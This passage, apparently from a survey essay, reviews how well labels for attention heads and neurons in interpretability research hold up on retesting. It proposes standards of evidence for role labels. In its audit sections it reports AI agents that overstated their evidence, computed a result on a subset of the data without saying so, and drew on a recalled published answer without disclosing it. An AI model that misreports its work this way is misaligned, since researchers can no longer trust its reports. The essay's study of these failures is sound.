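Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained networks that combine such operations by representation theory. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every operation so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations. In this account, the network turns the inputs a and b into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer:

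score for c = trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹

The trace, which is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal, is largest when the product is the identity matrix, and this happens when c is the right answer. For turns of a dial, ρ(a) is a rotation and the trace equals 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the account extends Nanda and colleagues' account of addition to other groups. Researchers hoped that all networks trained on groups would use the same method.

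Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave a different explanation in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. One kind of coset is the set of all shuffles that move the card in a given position to the same new position. If one shuffle moves the card in position 3 to position 2, and the next moves the card in position 2 to position 1, the combined shuffle moves the card in position 3 to position 1. A network can identify the combined shuffle from enough facts of this kind.

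The two accounts sound incompatible, but the evidence for one can easily be evidence for the other. Write a shuffle of three cards as a 3 × 3 matrix, with a 1 in row i and column k if the card in position k moves to position i, and zeros elsewhere. These matrices are a representation. If A is the matrix of the later shuffle and B that of the earlier one, the entry of the product AB for "position 3 moves to position 1" is

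A₁₁B₁₃ + A₁₂B₂₃ + A₁₃B₃₃

Each term checks one route from 3 to 1. The middle term is 1 only if the earlier shuffle moves 3 to 2 and the later one moves 2 to 1. A neuron can compute this term without multiplying, as the larger of 0 and A₁₂ + B₂₃ − 1. So a network that only checks cosets also multiplies the matrices of a representation, and we can't tell which account is right by finding those matrix entries inside a network.

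A more telling test is whether a neuron responds equally to every shuffle in a coset. A coset detector must do so, but a network that multiplied matrices written in other coordinates could respond differently to each shuffle. McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues trained networks on shuffles under the same conditions as the earlier work and found coset circuits, which they say refutes the claim that the representation method is universal.

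"Refutes" is fair as a verdict on how those networks compute, but representation theory still helps describe them. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, combined the representation and coset accounts into what they call a ρ-set circuit. A ρ-set is a finite set of vectors that the matrices of a representation ρ only rearrange. In the three-card example, the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) form such a set, because every shuffle matrix turns each of them into one of the three. For any two of these vectors, the shuffles that turn the first into the second form a coset. The representation supplies the vectors, and the cosets are the sets of operations that the network treats alike. The original label, matrix multiplication, is best counted as revised.

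### What a compact proof adds

Wu and colleagues also wrote and ran compact proofs for their networks. A compact proof guarantees a minimum accuracy with less computation than running the network on every input. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, so there are 14,400 pairs of shuffles. Running the network on every pair would prove its accuracy but would not explain how it works. A proof that takes less computation has to use some regularity in the network, and an explanation supplies one.

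The earlier sum with 7 shows how such a proof can work. With two frequencies, the right answer always leads by at least 1.60, because the lead depends only on how far c is from the right answer. Suppose a real network's scores follow that formula plus a leftover that the explanation doesn't cover. If we can show from the weights that the leftover can't change any score by more than 0.7, the right answer must still lead by at least 1.60 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.2. That guarantees the correct answer on all 49 pairs without running any of them. If the leftover could be as large as 0.9, there would be no guarantee, even if the network got every pair right.

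A compact proof therefore penalises gaps in an explanation that an average can hide. The researcher must either treat an unexplained component as potentially harmful or use computation to check what it does. In causal scrubbing, by contrast, a researcher can raise the score by exempting a component from the test.

A successful proof shows that the network contains the structure described and that this structure is enough to guarantee the behaviour. That is more than most tests of labels can establish, though it doesn't rule out other explanations. A failed proof doesn't refute the explanation, since the bound on the leftover may just be too pessimistic.

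### Every explanation of a tiny network

The disputes about arithmetic are between explanations that researchers happened to think of. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) instead lists the possible explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

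A simpler network shows how one neuron can have several acceptable labels. Suppose the inputs are A and B, neuron P has the value A + 2B, and neuron Q has the value 2A + B:

| A | B | Neuron P | Neuron Q | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

To label a neuron with a logical operation, a researcher has to decide which of its values count as "yes". At least three choices work:

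- P means "A or B" (yes from 1 upwards) and Q means "A and B" (yes only at 3). The answer is 1 when P says yes and Q says no.
- P means "A and B" and Q means "A or B", with the cut-offs exchanged.
- P means "B" and Q means "A" (yes from 2 upwards for both). The answer is 1 when they differ.

All three give the right answer for every input, though they assign P three different jobs.

Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits by running each possible part of their XOR network with everything else removed. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. The neurons in each circuit could be consistently read as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways, for a total of 45,543 readings.

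To test whether interventions would rule most of these out, the researchers also searched in the other direction. They started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where changing the neurons always had the effect expected from one of the algorithms. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even a perfect score on an intervention test didn't settle which algorithm the network used or where.

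Some of this variety is harmless, because a search through all circuits includes the full network and any smaller circuit that keeps a useless neuron. But matches to two different algorithms do conflict, because the algorithms use different intermediate steps.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of matched algorithms and locations rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. But networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. These counts can't be extrapolated to language models, which compute far more than XOR. However, Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

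### Two circuits with 4% in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in GPT-2, using the Mary-and-John task among others. Their method searches for a small set of connections that can do the task with all others set to zero. It then searches again, with a penalty for reusing connections it has already chosen.

It found one set of 1,158 connections and another of 1,289, out of roughly 32,500. Each set scored the right name higher than the wrong one every time. The two sets shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those used by either. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance. It was small, but about double the 46 or so connections that two random sets of those sizes would share.

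The 20 searches with the penalty produced circuits that averaged 99.6% accuracy, but of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all of them. The same pattern appeared without the penalty, when the searches differed only in their random starting points, and with other search methods. With one established method, changing only the order in which it considered the heads of a layer changed the circuit.

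Chen and colleagues argue that several mechanisms for the task are active whenever the model runs normally, unlike the backup name movers, which take over when others fail. The experiments show only that each set of connections can do the task in isolation. A search that optimises for this may find a method that the intact model doesn't rely on.

Their smallest circuit, for example, has three connections: from the input to the first MLP, from there to head 10.7, and from that head to the output. It chose the right name 86.7% of the time, even though head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head, which lowers the right answer's score in the intact model. The circuit probably works because the three connections give the head information about what to write but not about where to attend, so it attends to all the words about equally. It would then lower the score of "John", which occurs twice, more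 than that of "Mary", which occurs once. That would solve the task without any name mover.

The circuits also have more in common than the 4.1% figure suggests. The 11 connections common to all 20 circuits were over 90% accurate on their own, so the circuits for this task do seem to share a core. That core isn't essential, though. When Chen and colleagues searched separately on sentences that begin "Mary and John" and on those that begin "John and Mary", they found accurate circuits that used none of the three connections in the smallest one.

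How much circuits vary also depends on what they have to reproduce. Circuits found with a method called Edge Pruning overlapped by as little as 6.4% when trained only to choose the right name, but by at least 34% when trained to match the model's whole set of predictions. A more demanding test reduces the number of possible explanations, though in this case more than one still passed.

### Overlap that comes from breaking ties

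Two circuits that share few connections might still use the same heads, and shared heads would matter more for functional labels. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) show that a comparison of heads can easily mislead. They trained transformers to predict steps in short logical proofs, then compared an ordinary network with one whose training forced 75% of the weights to zero.

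The lists of each network's ten most important attention heads had an overlap of 0.666, measured as the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in either. But many heads had equal scores, and the software had broken ties by taking the heads in numerical order. When ties were broken at random, the overlap fell to 0.028.

Suppose heads 1 to 50 tie for ten places in both networks. Taking them in numerical order puts heads 1 to 10 on both lists, for an overlap of 1, but that agreement comes entirely from the numbering. Choosing at random would put about two heads on both lists, for an overlap of about 0.11. Another version of the abstract of *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* even describes the set of selected heads as stable.

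The overlap was 0.163 when comparing groups of connections instead of heads, and random selection weighted by score would give 0.155. But Sheng and Fu found evidence that some parts have a specific function. Some proofs in their data need one rule and others combine several. In the 75%-zero network, they ablated the components that appeared only in the circuits for combined proofs. Depending on the task, accuracy on combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or above.

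### Circuits that differ only on paper

Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, varying only how common the words were. Circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and used different connections, so a researcher might have labelled some connections as specialised for rare words.

The label would have been wrong, because connections that appeared only in the rare-word circuits also helped with common words, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core found in most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Swapping internal values between runs on rare and common words also showed that the values were interchangeable. The researchers call this false impression "phantom specialization".

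A failure to find differences means little if the test can't detect them, so the team also tested small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or giving a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of these models, and the original tests detected the difference. The tests compare connections between whole heads and MLPs, though, so they could miss specialisation among the features inside a component.

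The way researchers score a circuit can hide the problem. Many tests keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. In this study, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

These results are less worrying for functional labels than Chen and colleagues' results first seem. Many different diagrams of a circuit may be compatible with the claim that certain heads copy names, but they conflict with the claim that a particular diagram shows *the* mechanism, or that a component has a special role because one search selected it and another didn't.

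### Does an account have to be unique?

One reply, which Méloux and colleagues set out without fully endorsing, is that a useful explanation needn't be the only one. On this pragmatic standard, an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network will do or lets people control it. In classical mechanics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. In the dispute over patches along unused directions, Wu, Geiger and colleagues similarly defended their method partly by arguing that its results predict and control behaviour.

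The reply is convincing when the competing accounts agree on everything that matters for their intended use. For example, Marks and colleagues reduced a classifier's reliance on gender using labels that only had to be roughly right.

But accounts that agree on the usual inputs can differ in other cases. The three readings of neuron P all give the right XOR answers, yet they make different predictions about replacing its value of 1 with 3. If P means "A or B", nothing should change, because both values count as "yes". If P means either "A and B" or "B", the replacement turns a "no" into a "yes" and could change the answer. Clock and pizza networks can also both add perfectly, but only the pizza account predicts that a damaged network will fail first on numbers from opposite sides of the circle. Finding out which account is right can therefore help predict where a network will fail.

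Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. In Méloux and colleagues' networks, no single explanation was the simplest, and it would be odd to reject an entirely different algorithm because it uses one more neuron. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out as well as those it includes. This takes a lot of computation in a large model, but without a requirement like this, a developer who can choose between explanations that pass the tests could give a regulator contradictory statements about the same model.

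## How many labels have survived, by count?

Nobody has drawn a random sample of functional labels and retested each one, so the share that would survive is unknown. The closest studies measure related things, such as how often an AI agent arrives at the published label or how strongly papers word their claims.

One early attempt, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tests whether each of six published circuits preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is concentrated in the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. Circuits hard-coded into a model met these criteria well, while circuits discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. But these criteria test the identity claim, so a circuit could meet all of them even if every head were misnamed.

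### An AI agent re-analyses six circuits

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, came closer to testing role claims. For each of six published circuits, they gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the list of components, without the labels, and 20 prompts for the task. The agent studied one component at a time. It could inspect attention patterns, patch activations and see which tokens a component's output favoured, and it wrote new prompts to test its guesses. GPT-5 then matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published descriptions for that circuit.

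Agreement was fairly high but seldom perfect. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments of its own, did about as well. Agreement is hard to compare between tasks because GPT-5 had to pick one of the published descriptions even if none fitted. A random pick would be right half the time for the greater-than circuit, which has only two groups of components, but about one time in seven for the Mary-and-John (IOI) circuit in Pythia-160M, which has seven.

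Some disagreements count against the published labels. Earlier work had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. That is still a strong tendency, so the label has some basis, but it describes less than half of what the head does on ordinary text.

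The other case comes from a task in which LLaMA-7B is told which object is in each box and has to name the contents of one box. The published account labels 40 heads "value fetchers", meaning that they attend to the right object and copy it. On 500 examples, the researchers measured how often each head attended most to the right object, how often its output favoured a wrong one, and how often replacing its output made the right answer more likely. Some of the heads didn't behave like value fetchers, though the label may well be true of the group as a whole.

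### The agent may have read the answers

Claude Opus 4.1 recalled the IOI circuit without being given any experimental results, correctly listing the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads by layer and number. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit but made mistakes. For instance, it described head 10.7 as lowering the subject's score, whereas in the published account the head lowers the correct answer's score.

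This was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions didn't use the published terms. For the box task, it said it didn't know the published findings, but it could still guess an algorithm much like the published one.

Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results for IOI with scrambled ones to find out how much the systems relied on memory. Performance barely changed until scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then dropped substantially. If the systems had relied only on memory, performance shouldn't have dropped at all. The stability below that point could come from memory, or from patterns clear enough to be detectable despite the scrambled results.

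Memory of the published answer would bias an agent towards agreeing with a famous label, so its agreement is weak evidence for the label and its disagreement is more informative.

### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also devised a test that doesn't need human descriptions. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model's predictions. The researchers swapped the weights that determine where two heads attend, then separately the weights that determine what they write, and averaged the two changes in the predictions. This gives a distance between the heads. They then scored each grouping of heads with a standard measure, the silhouette score, which for one head is

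score = (average distance to the nearest other group − average distance to its own group) / the larger of the two

A head with an average distance of 0.2 to its own group and 0.3 to the nearest other group scores 0.33. A negative score means the head is more interchangeable with heads from another group than with its own. The table gives the average score for each grouping and, for the agent, both the mean and the best result over repeated runs.

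| Task | Model | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups, mean | Agent's groups, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colours of objects | GPT-2 medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Contents of boxes | LLaMA-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

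Greater-than is missing, presumably because all eight of its heads belong to one group. On the other five tasks, the published groups clearly beat random ones, so they reflect real similarities between heads. But the agent's best grouping scored higher still on three tasks, and the published score for the colour task is close to zero. The test also can't check whether the labels are correct, because three heads labelled name movers might be perfectly interchangeable and all do something other than move names.

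### Counting strong words

In their paper on causal claims, Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and graded each claim's method and wording on the same three-step scale. The lowest step covers correlations, the middle step covers the effects of interventions, and the highest covers statements about what would have happened in a particular case, or about a mechanism being necessary or unique. Activation patching belongs on the middle step, while phrases such as "this head performs" or "the circuit" belong on the highest.

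Of the 185 gradable claims, 53.5% had wording stronger than the method supports. The share was highest in papers that search for circuits (an average of 64% per paper) and lowest in applied work (35%). In 12 cases, the overstatement came only from a conventional phrase, such as "the circuit" for the circuit the paper had found. If those 12 don't count as overstated, the figure falls to 47.0%.

The rate measures whether a paper's wording goes beyond its evidence. On this scale, almost any role label that rests on patching is too strong, because it says what a component does. But a label can be too strong for its original evidence and still turn out to be right. One paper in the sample, which Joshi and colleagues describe without naming, claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm. Its wording went beyond its methods, but several groups have since replicated its findings. Joshi and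 colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy.

The grading is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 did most of it, and when seven language models graded the same claims, their agreement on the size of the gap was moderate (0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The sample wasn't random. Lin and Liu audited whether papers disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, and likewise didn't retest any labels.

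Joshi and colleagues recorded whether each claim had replicated, partly replicated or failed to replicate. This is much closer to a survival rate, but they published no figure for it.

### Does the code run?

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) audited 30 interpretability projects. Their system, MechEvalAgent, reads a project's report, reruns its code and tests its findings on new models or data. AI agents had produced 20 of the projects, of which ten replicated published work and ten answered open questions. People had written the other ten projects.

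More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one failure of coherence, such as a conclusion that the results didn't support. In one replication of the IOI circuit, an AI agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its conclusion, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another project, the agent computed a correlation from only the first 20 examples and did not disclose this. It got 0.66, compared with 0.72 on the full data.

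The standard was strict, since a project failed a check if it failed in any of three runs, and a missing software package or a broken notebook file could cause a failure. AI agents produced two thirds of the sample, so the 90% can't be used as the failure rate for published papers. Even for the ten human projects, a crash doesn't show whether a head's label is accurate. The audit is useful because it shows how much can go wrong before anyone tests a label. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found, plus 51 that they missed.

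### Thirteen verdicts

Mechanistic Validity, a website that names no authors, grades 13 well-known claims by the strength of their evidence:

| Verdict | Claims |
|---|---|
| Validated within scope | Modular addition; superposition (the theory that networks pack many features into fewer dimensions) |
| Triangulated | Induction heads |
| Causally suggestive | IOI circuit; greater-than circuit; successor heads; copy suppression; docstring circuit; knowledge neurons and ROME; a model of the board in a network that plays Othello |
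| Proposed | Sparse autoencoder features; probing classifiers; gender-bias circuits |

Only three of the 13 claims rank above "causally suggestive", and two of those come from toy models. Several entries, such as superposition (a theory) and probing (a method), aren't labels for components.

The verdicts also differ from the outcomes in the earlier sections. The site treats modular addition as the best-understood case in the field and induction heads as the best-understood case in real models, yet later work has revised parts of both accounts. These judgements are compatible because Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* defines a verdict as an assessment of how well established a claim is, and a claim can have excellent evidence overall while one step needs a better description.

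The site's entry for the docstring circuit, which helps a small model complete the documentation of Python functions, shows that a label can go further than the evidence supports, even when the evidence is good. The heads are labeled as binding variables, but they might just copy from the right position. According to the site, the published tests don't distinguish the two.

### Greater-than and successor heads

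In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien described the greater-than circuit, which completes war dates such as "1711 to 17", as having two parts. Attention heads find the starting year, and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, re-examines the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that approximates the MLPs using features that are seldom active. Goodfire found features that promote later years, much as the original neurons did, but the results were messier overall. One of the most influential features promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another was active only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, another only when it was 11, and another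 promoted even numbers after odd ones.

These results don't contradict the greater-than label for these MLPs, because a collection of narrow rules could together produce a greater-than comparison. They don't confirm it either, because Goodfire selected the features using a single prompt, which would favour ones specific to 11, and because the features belong to the transcoder, which may divide the computation differently from GPT-2's own neurons. The label is therefore best classed as untested.

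Successor heads are a better candidate for a label that has held. Given a member of an ordered sequence, such as "Monday" or "3", a successor head raises the score of the next one. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) cites work from 2024 that found such heads in several large language models. According to *Mechanistic Validity*, the case for them is stronger than for circuits built around one task, because the same heads handle numbers, days and other sequences. The tally below excludes successor heads because handling several kinds of sequence doesn't amount to an independent retest.

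### The outcomes in one table

The table covers the labels followed in the earlier sections, plus the three from this section that have an outcome. It leaves out labels that were proposed as rivals or replacements, such as "function-vector head", "copy suppression", "entity cell" and "pizza", because most have had little testing of their own. It also leaves out claims that a component merely matters for a task.

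| Outcome | Labels | Number | Share of those tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | S-inhibition heads; duplicate-token heads | 2 | 10% |
| Narrowed | Induction heads as the main source of in-context learning; name movers; backup name movers; induction heads in the IOI circuit; sentiment neuron; BERT neuron 221; "starts with S" feature; line-width head and multiple-choice head in Claude Haiku 3.5; visual heads; previous-token head 2.6 in Pythia-160M; value fetchers | 12 | 60% |
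| Revised | Two-step account of induction heads; negative name movers; knowledge neurons as stores of facts; heads that compare the numbers of parentheses; clock algorithm; matrix multiplication in group networks | 6 | 30% |
| Overturned | None | 0 | 0% |
| Untested | Previous-token heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit; middle MLP layers as stores of facts; greater-than MLPs | 3 | – |

Of the 20 tested labels, 14 (70%) still accurately describe at least part of what the component does, but only two remain accurate as stated.

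Several of these classifications are debatable. A stricter judge might call the knowledge-neuron label overturned, since the new description has little to do with facts. The visual-head label is also close to overturned, because heads chosen by the published "gaze head" recipe did no better than random ones. If claims that a component matters counted as labels, the role of middle MLP layers in factual recall would be a third label that held.

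An outcome also doesn't measure how much of the behaviour a component explains. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) classes seven heads as name movers, compared with three in the original study, and reports that these seven restored only 11.7% of the effect on the IOI task.

### Why 10% isn't a survival rate

These 20 labels are far from a random sample. Even if they were one, two successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

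Researchers tend to retest famous labels. Six of the 20, including both that held, come from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, which researchers keep choosing to study. Geng and colleagues used it as a reference circuit, along with the circuits for greater-than, docstrings and acronyms, and Haklay and colleagues' six tasks include three of those four. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* applies a set of formal tests to two networks, and the only existing analysis it examines is the well-known account of modular addition. Famous labels may have had better evidence from the start, in which case obscure ones would do worse. But famous labels also get more scrutiny, and almost any label will need some correction if enough people examine it.

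Publication bias probably lowers the figure. Suppose researchers retest 100 labels, and 60 hold while 40 need changes. If they publish 80% of the changes but only 20% of the confirmations, the literature will have 32 corrections and 12 confirmations. A reader would conclude that 27% of labels hold, when the true figure is 60%. Some entries in the table, such as the labels for BERT neuron 221 and the "starts with S" feature, are there only because they come from papers about how such labels mislead.

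The table also excludes labels produced in bulk. The largest retested set is the 300 neuron descriptions by GPT-4, many of which would count as narrowed or worse. These would so outnumber the other 20 labels that the result would mostly reflect GPT-4's performance in 2023.

AI systems have also begun to label the roles of attention heads. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that named a head in Pythia-1B for its role in reporting what someone else believes. Setting that head to zero cut accuracy on such questions from 86% to 34%. The system also reproduced 16 existing papers, but this was a test of the system's reliability, not of the papers' labels. If such systems become common, the group of untested labels could soon be much larger than all the other groups combined.

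### Has any finding stood the test of time?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that new findings in the field have regularly caused excitement but "none have stood the test of time". They give five examples: pictures of what activates a neuron, maps of the parts of an image that influence a decision, the BERT neurons whose meaning changed with the dataset, a circuit in DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and sparse autoencoders.

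Three of these are techniques, and a technique can disappoint even if some of the labels it produced are right. The BERT and Chinchilla examples do fit the argument. In Chinchilla, the components researchers had identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Both examples count as narrowing here.

The claim is wrong as a statement about every finding. The S-inhibition label let researchers predict the effect of an intervention on a different task in a larger model, and the basic behaviour of induction heads has replicated in many models. But Hendrycks and Hiscott also make a more careful claim, that after researchers announce the single role of a neuron or circuit, people eventually find "various exceptions to the mechanism's assumed simple role". The table supports this second claim well. It is true of all 12 narrowed labels, and several of the revised labels began to fail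 in the same way.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as survival. If a label has to be right on every input, a narrowed label has failed, and 18 of the 20 did not survive. Most of them are still useful as a rough guide to what a component does. Neither standard gives much reassurance about frontier models, because the two labels that met the stricter standard both belong to heads in GPT-2 small.

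## What evidence should a role label have?

Only two of the 20 retested labels still hold exactly as first stated. Many of the others had good evidence that the component mattered, but the label described more than that evidence showed. Several researchers have proposed standards for the evidence a role label needs.

Quirke offers the most concrete one, a ladder of four kinds of evidence about an attention head:

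- **Necessity:** ablating the head damages the behaviour.
- **Decodability:** a probe can read from the head's output what the prompt asks for.
- **Same-prompt repair:** after an ablation, putting the head's original output back restores the behaviour.
- **Cross-prompt transfer:** copying the head's output into a different prompt makes the model do what the first prompt asked for.

A name like "addition head" suggests that the head carries something that would mean "add" wherever it appeared. Only the fourth test checks this.

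### An addition signal that wasn't

Quirke looked for important heads in versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters. He used five kinds of question, about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and clock times. The results for clock times in Qwen looked especially promising. Ablating a set of five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, which typically leaves it with about 15% of its former probability. The same ablation lowered it by at most 0.486 nats on any other kind of question, which leaves about 62%. A simple probe could also identify the kind of question from the selected heads' outputs.

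The leading head in the set is the first head of the first layer. When Quirke ablated it alone, restoring its original output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 6%. (For all five heads together, the figures were 72% and 48%.) So the leading head has most of its effect while the model reads the question, which is when a signal meaning "add" or "subtract" would be useful.

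Suppose one prompt asks for the time three hours after 5 o'clock, and another for the time three hours before it. The answers are 8 and 2. If the head carries "add", copying its state from the first prompt into the second should make the model favour 8. When Quirke made such swaps, the log-probability of the first prompt's answer did rise, by 1.209 nats, making it about 3.4 times as likely. But when he copied the state from a differently worded prompt that asked for the *same* operation as the second, the corresponding rise was 1.338 nats, or about 3.8 times:

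effect specific to the operation = 1.209 − 1.338 = −0.129 nats

Impossible answers also became more likely. The head was transferring general content from the other prompt, and the change of operation had no additional effect. Without the control, the head would have seemed to switch the model from subtraction to addition.

Quirke lists six single heads and two sets of five heads that passed the first three tests and could plausibly have passed the fourth, but none did. One comparison head in Llama had a repair score of 95%, yet moving its state made the other prompt's answer less likely by 0.21 nats.

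For arithmetic in Qwen, the label "arithmetic head" would have failed even earlier. It would have been a natural name because one head accounted for most of the damage. But in a larger test with 120 sums, the ablation lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on arithmetic and by up to 10 points on other questions, mostly those about times.

### What a failed transfer means

Quirke ran the full transfer test, with its controls, on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type. Each question type had only 25 questions with fixed wording.

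A failed transfer is also informative only if the method would have detected a successful one. To check this, Quirke added a known function vector to Qwen prompts that left the task open, and success on comparisons rose from 26.7% to 80.0%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, success stayed at 0% with the same vector.

He also trained a tiny transformer three times to add and subtract. In one run, the model learned to store its instruction in a single compact state. Overwriting that state raised the share of answers that followed the new instruction from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best random control. The other two runs didn't form a strong state of this kind, so he couldn't use them to test the method.

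In the main experiments, the transplanted state always competed with an explicit instruction, and nobody knows whether the large models hold such instructions compactly. So the failures are a good reason not to call these heads carriers of an operation, but they aren't evidence that Qwen has no such carrier elsewhere, and Quirke doesn't claim they are.

Not every label should have to pass this test. If a head's role is to track what the prompt is about, moving its output to another prompt should carry over the general content of the first. The test suits labels that imply a signal that can be moved between prompts, and some heads pass a version of it. When Feucht and colleagues moved the outputs of function-vector heads from one translation prompt to another, the language of the answer changed but its meaning didn't.

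### Controls without the named content

The same-operation control is one case of a more general rule. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) argues that every favourable result needs a control that resembles the original intervention as closely as possible but lacks the content the label names.

The experiments tested whether a model's explanation of an answer draws on what caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. With this sentence, three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. But across four models, the explanations attributed the answer to the expert at most 6.4% of the time.

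In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that closely tracked the expert's choice (R² = 0.95). Editing the model along it had a larger effect on how the explanation was likely to continue than editing along a random direction with similar geometry. These results were not enough to label it the "expert's choice" direction, because a control produced much of the same effect. When Eftekharizadeh repeated the whole fitting procedure with the experts' choices scrambled, the resulting direction had no information about the real choices but still produced 61% to 76% of the effect. In a fourth model, one test did show a larger effect than its control, but the two edits differed in size, which could explain the result.

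Eftekharizadeh also fixed the measurements, controls and pass marks before looking at the final test data. This guards against trying different layers and measures until something passes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) similarly argues for setting numerical thresholds in advance for claims such as "this head is an induction head". If a claim misses its threshold, the researcher can't quietly replace it with a weaker one.

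### Matching the wording to the experiment

Joshi and colleagues use the three steps from their audit of 186 claims as a guide to what a researcher may conclude. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

- **Association:** a probe predicts from a layer's values whether the model will refuse. The researcher may say that refusal is readable there, but not that the layer computes it.
- **Intervention:** changing those values changes how often the model refuses. The researcher may report this effect for the prompts tested, but may not call it *the* refusal mechanism or assume that it extends to new ways of tricking the model.
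- **Counterfactual:** on one prompt where the model gave harmful help, a particular change would have made it refuse. This conclusion covers that prompt and no others, unless the researcher also has an account of how the model works more generally.

They turn this into a checklist with seven items:

1. State exactly what you measured.
2. Say which step your method reaches.
3. Say which step your claim needs.
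4. If the claim needs a higher step than the method reaches, run a stronger test or weaken the claim.
5. List the alternative explanations you haven't ruled out.
6. Say what you varied to test whether the result is robust.
7. Say where the claim applies and where it stops.

The last item would have helped most with the labels that later work narrowed. For example, the label "Name mover in GPT-2 small, on 15 sentence templates" is clumsy, but no later finding has contradicted it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains that any measured effect is an average over a particular population of interventions, so every measured effect has limits of this kind.

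The checklist isn't entirely consistent with the audit. It gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association, but the audit's rules place "encodes" on the highest step. A researcher with only probe evidence could follow the checklist and write a sentence with "encodes" that is two steps too strong under the audit's rules.

The three steps also don't distinguish between types of intervention, which was the distinction that mattered most in Quirke's experiment. Ablation, repair and transfer are all interventions, so the Qwen head reaches the second step whether or not its state transfers. A researcher needs to match the claim to the specific intervention as well as to the step.

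### Stating what a conclusion depends on

An experiment supports a causal claim only under certain conditions, which Lin and Liu call identification assumptions. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the patch doesn't work through a route that the model normally leaves unused. Makelov and colleagues showed with their dormant unit how this assumption can fail.

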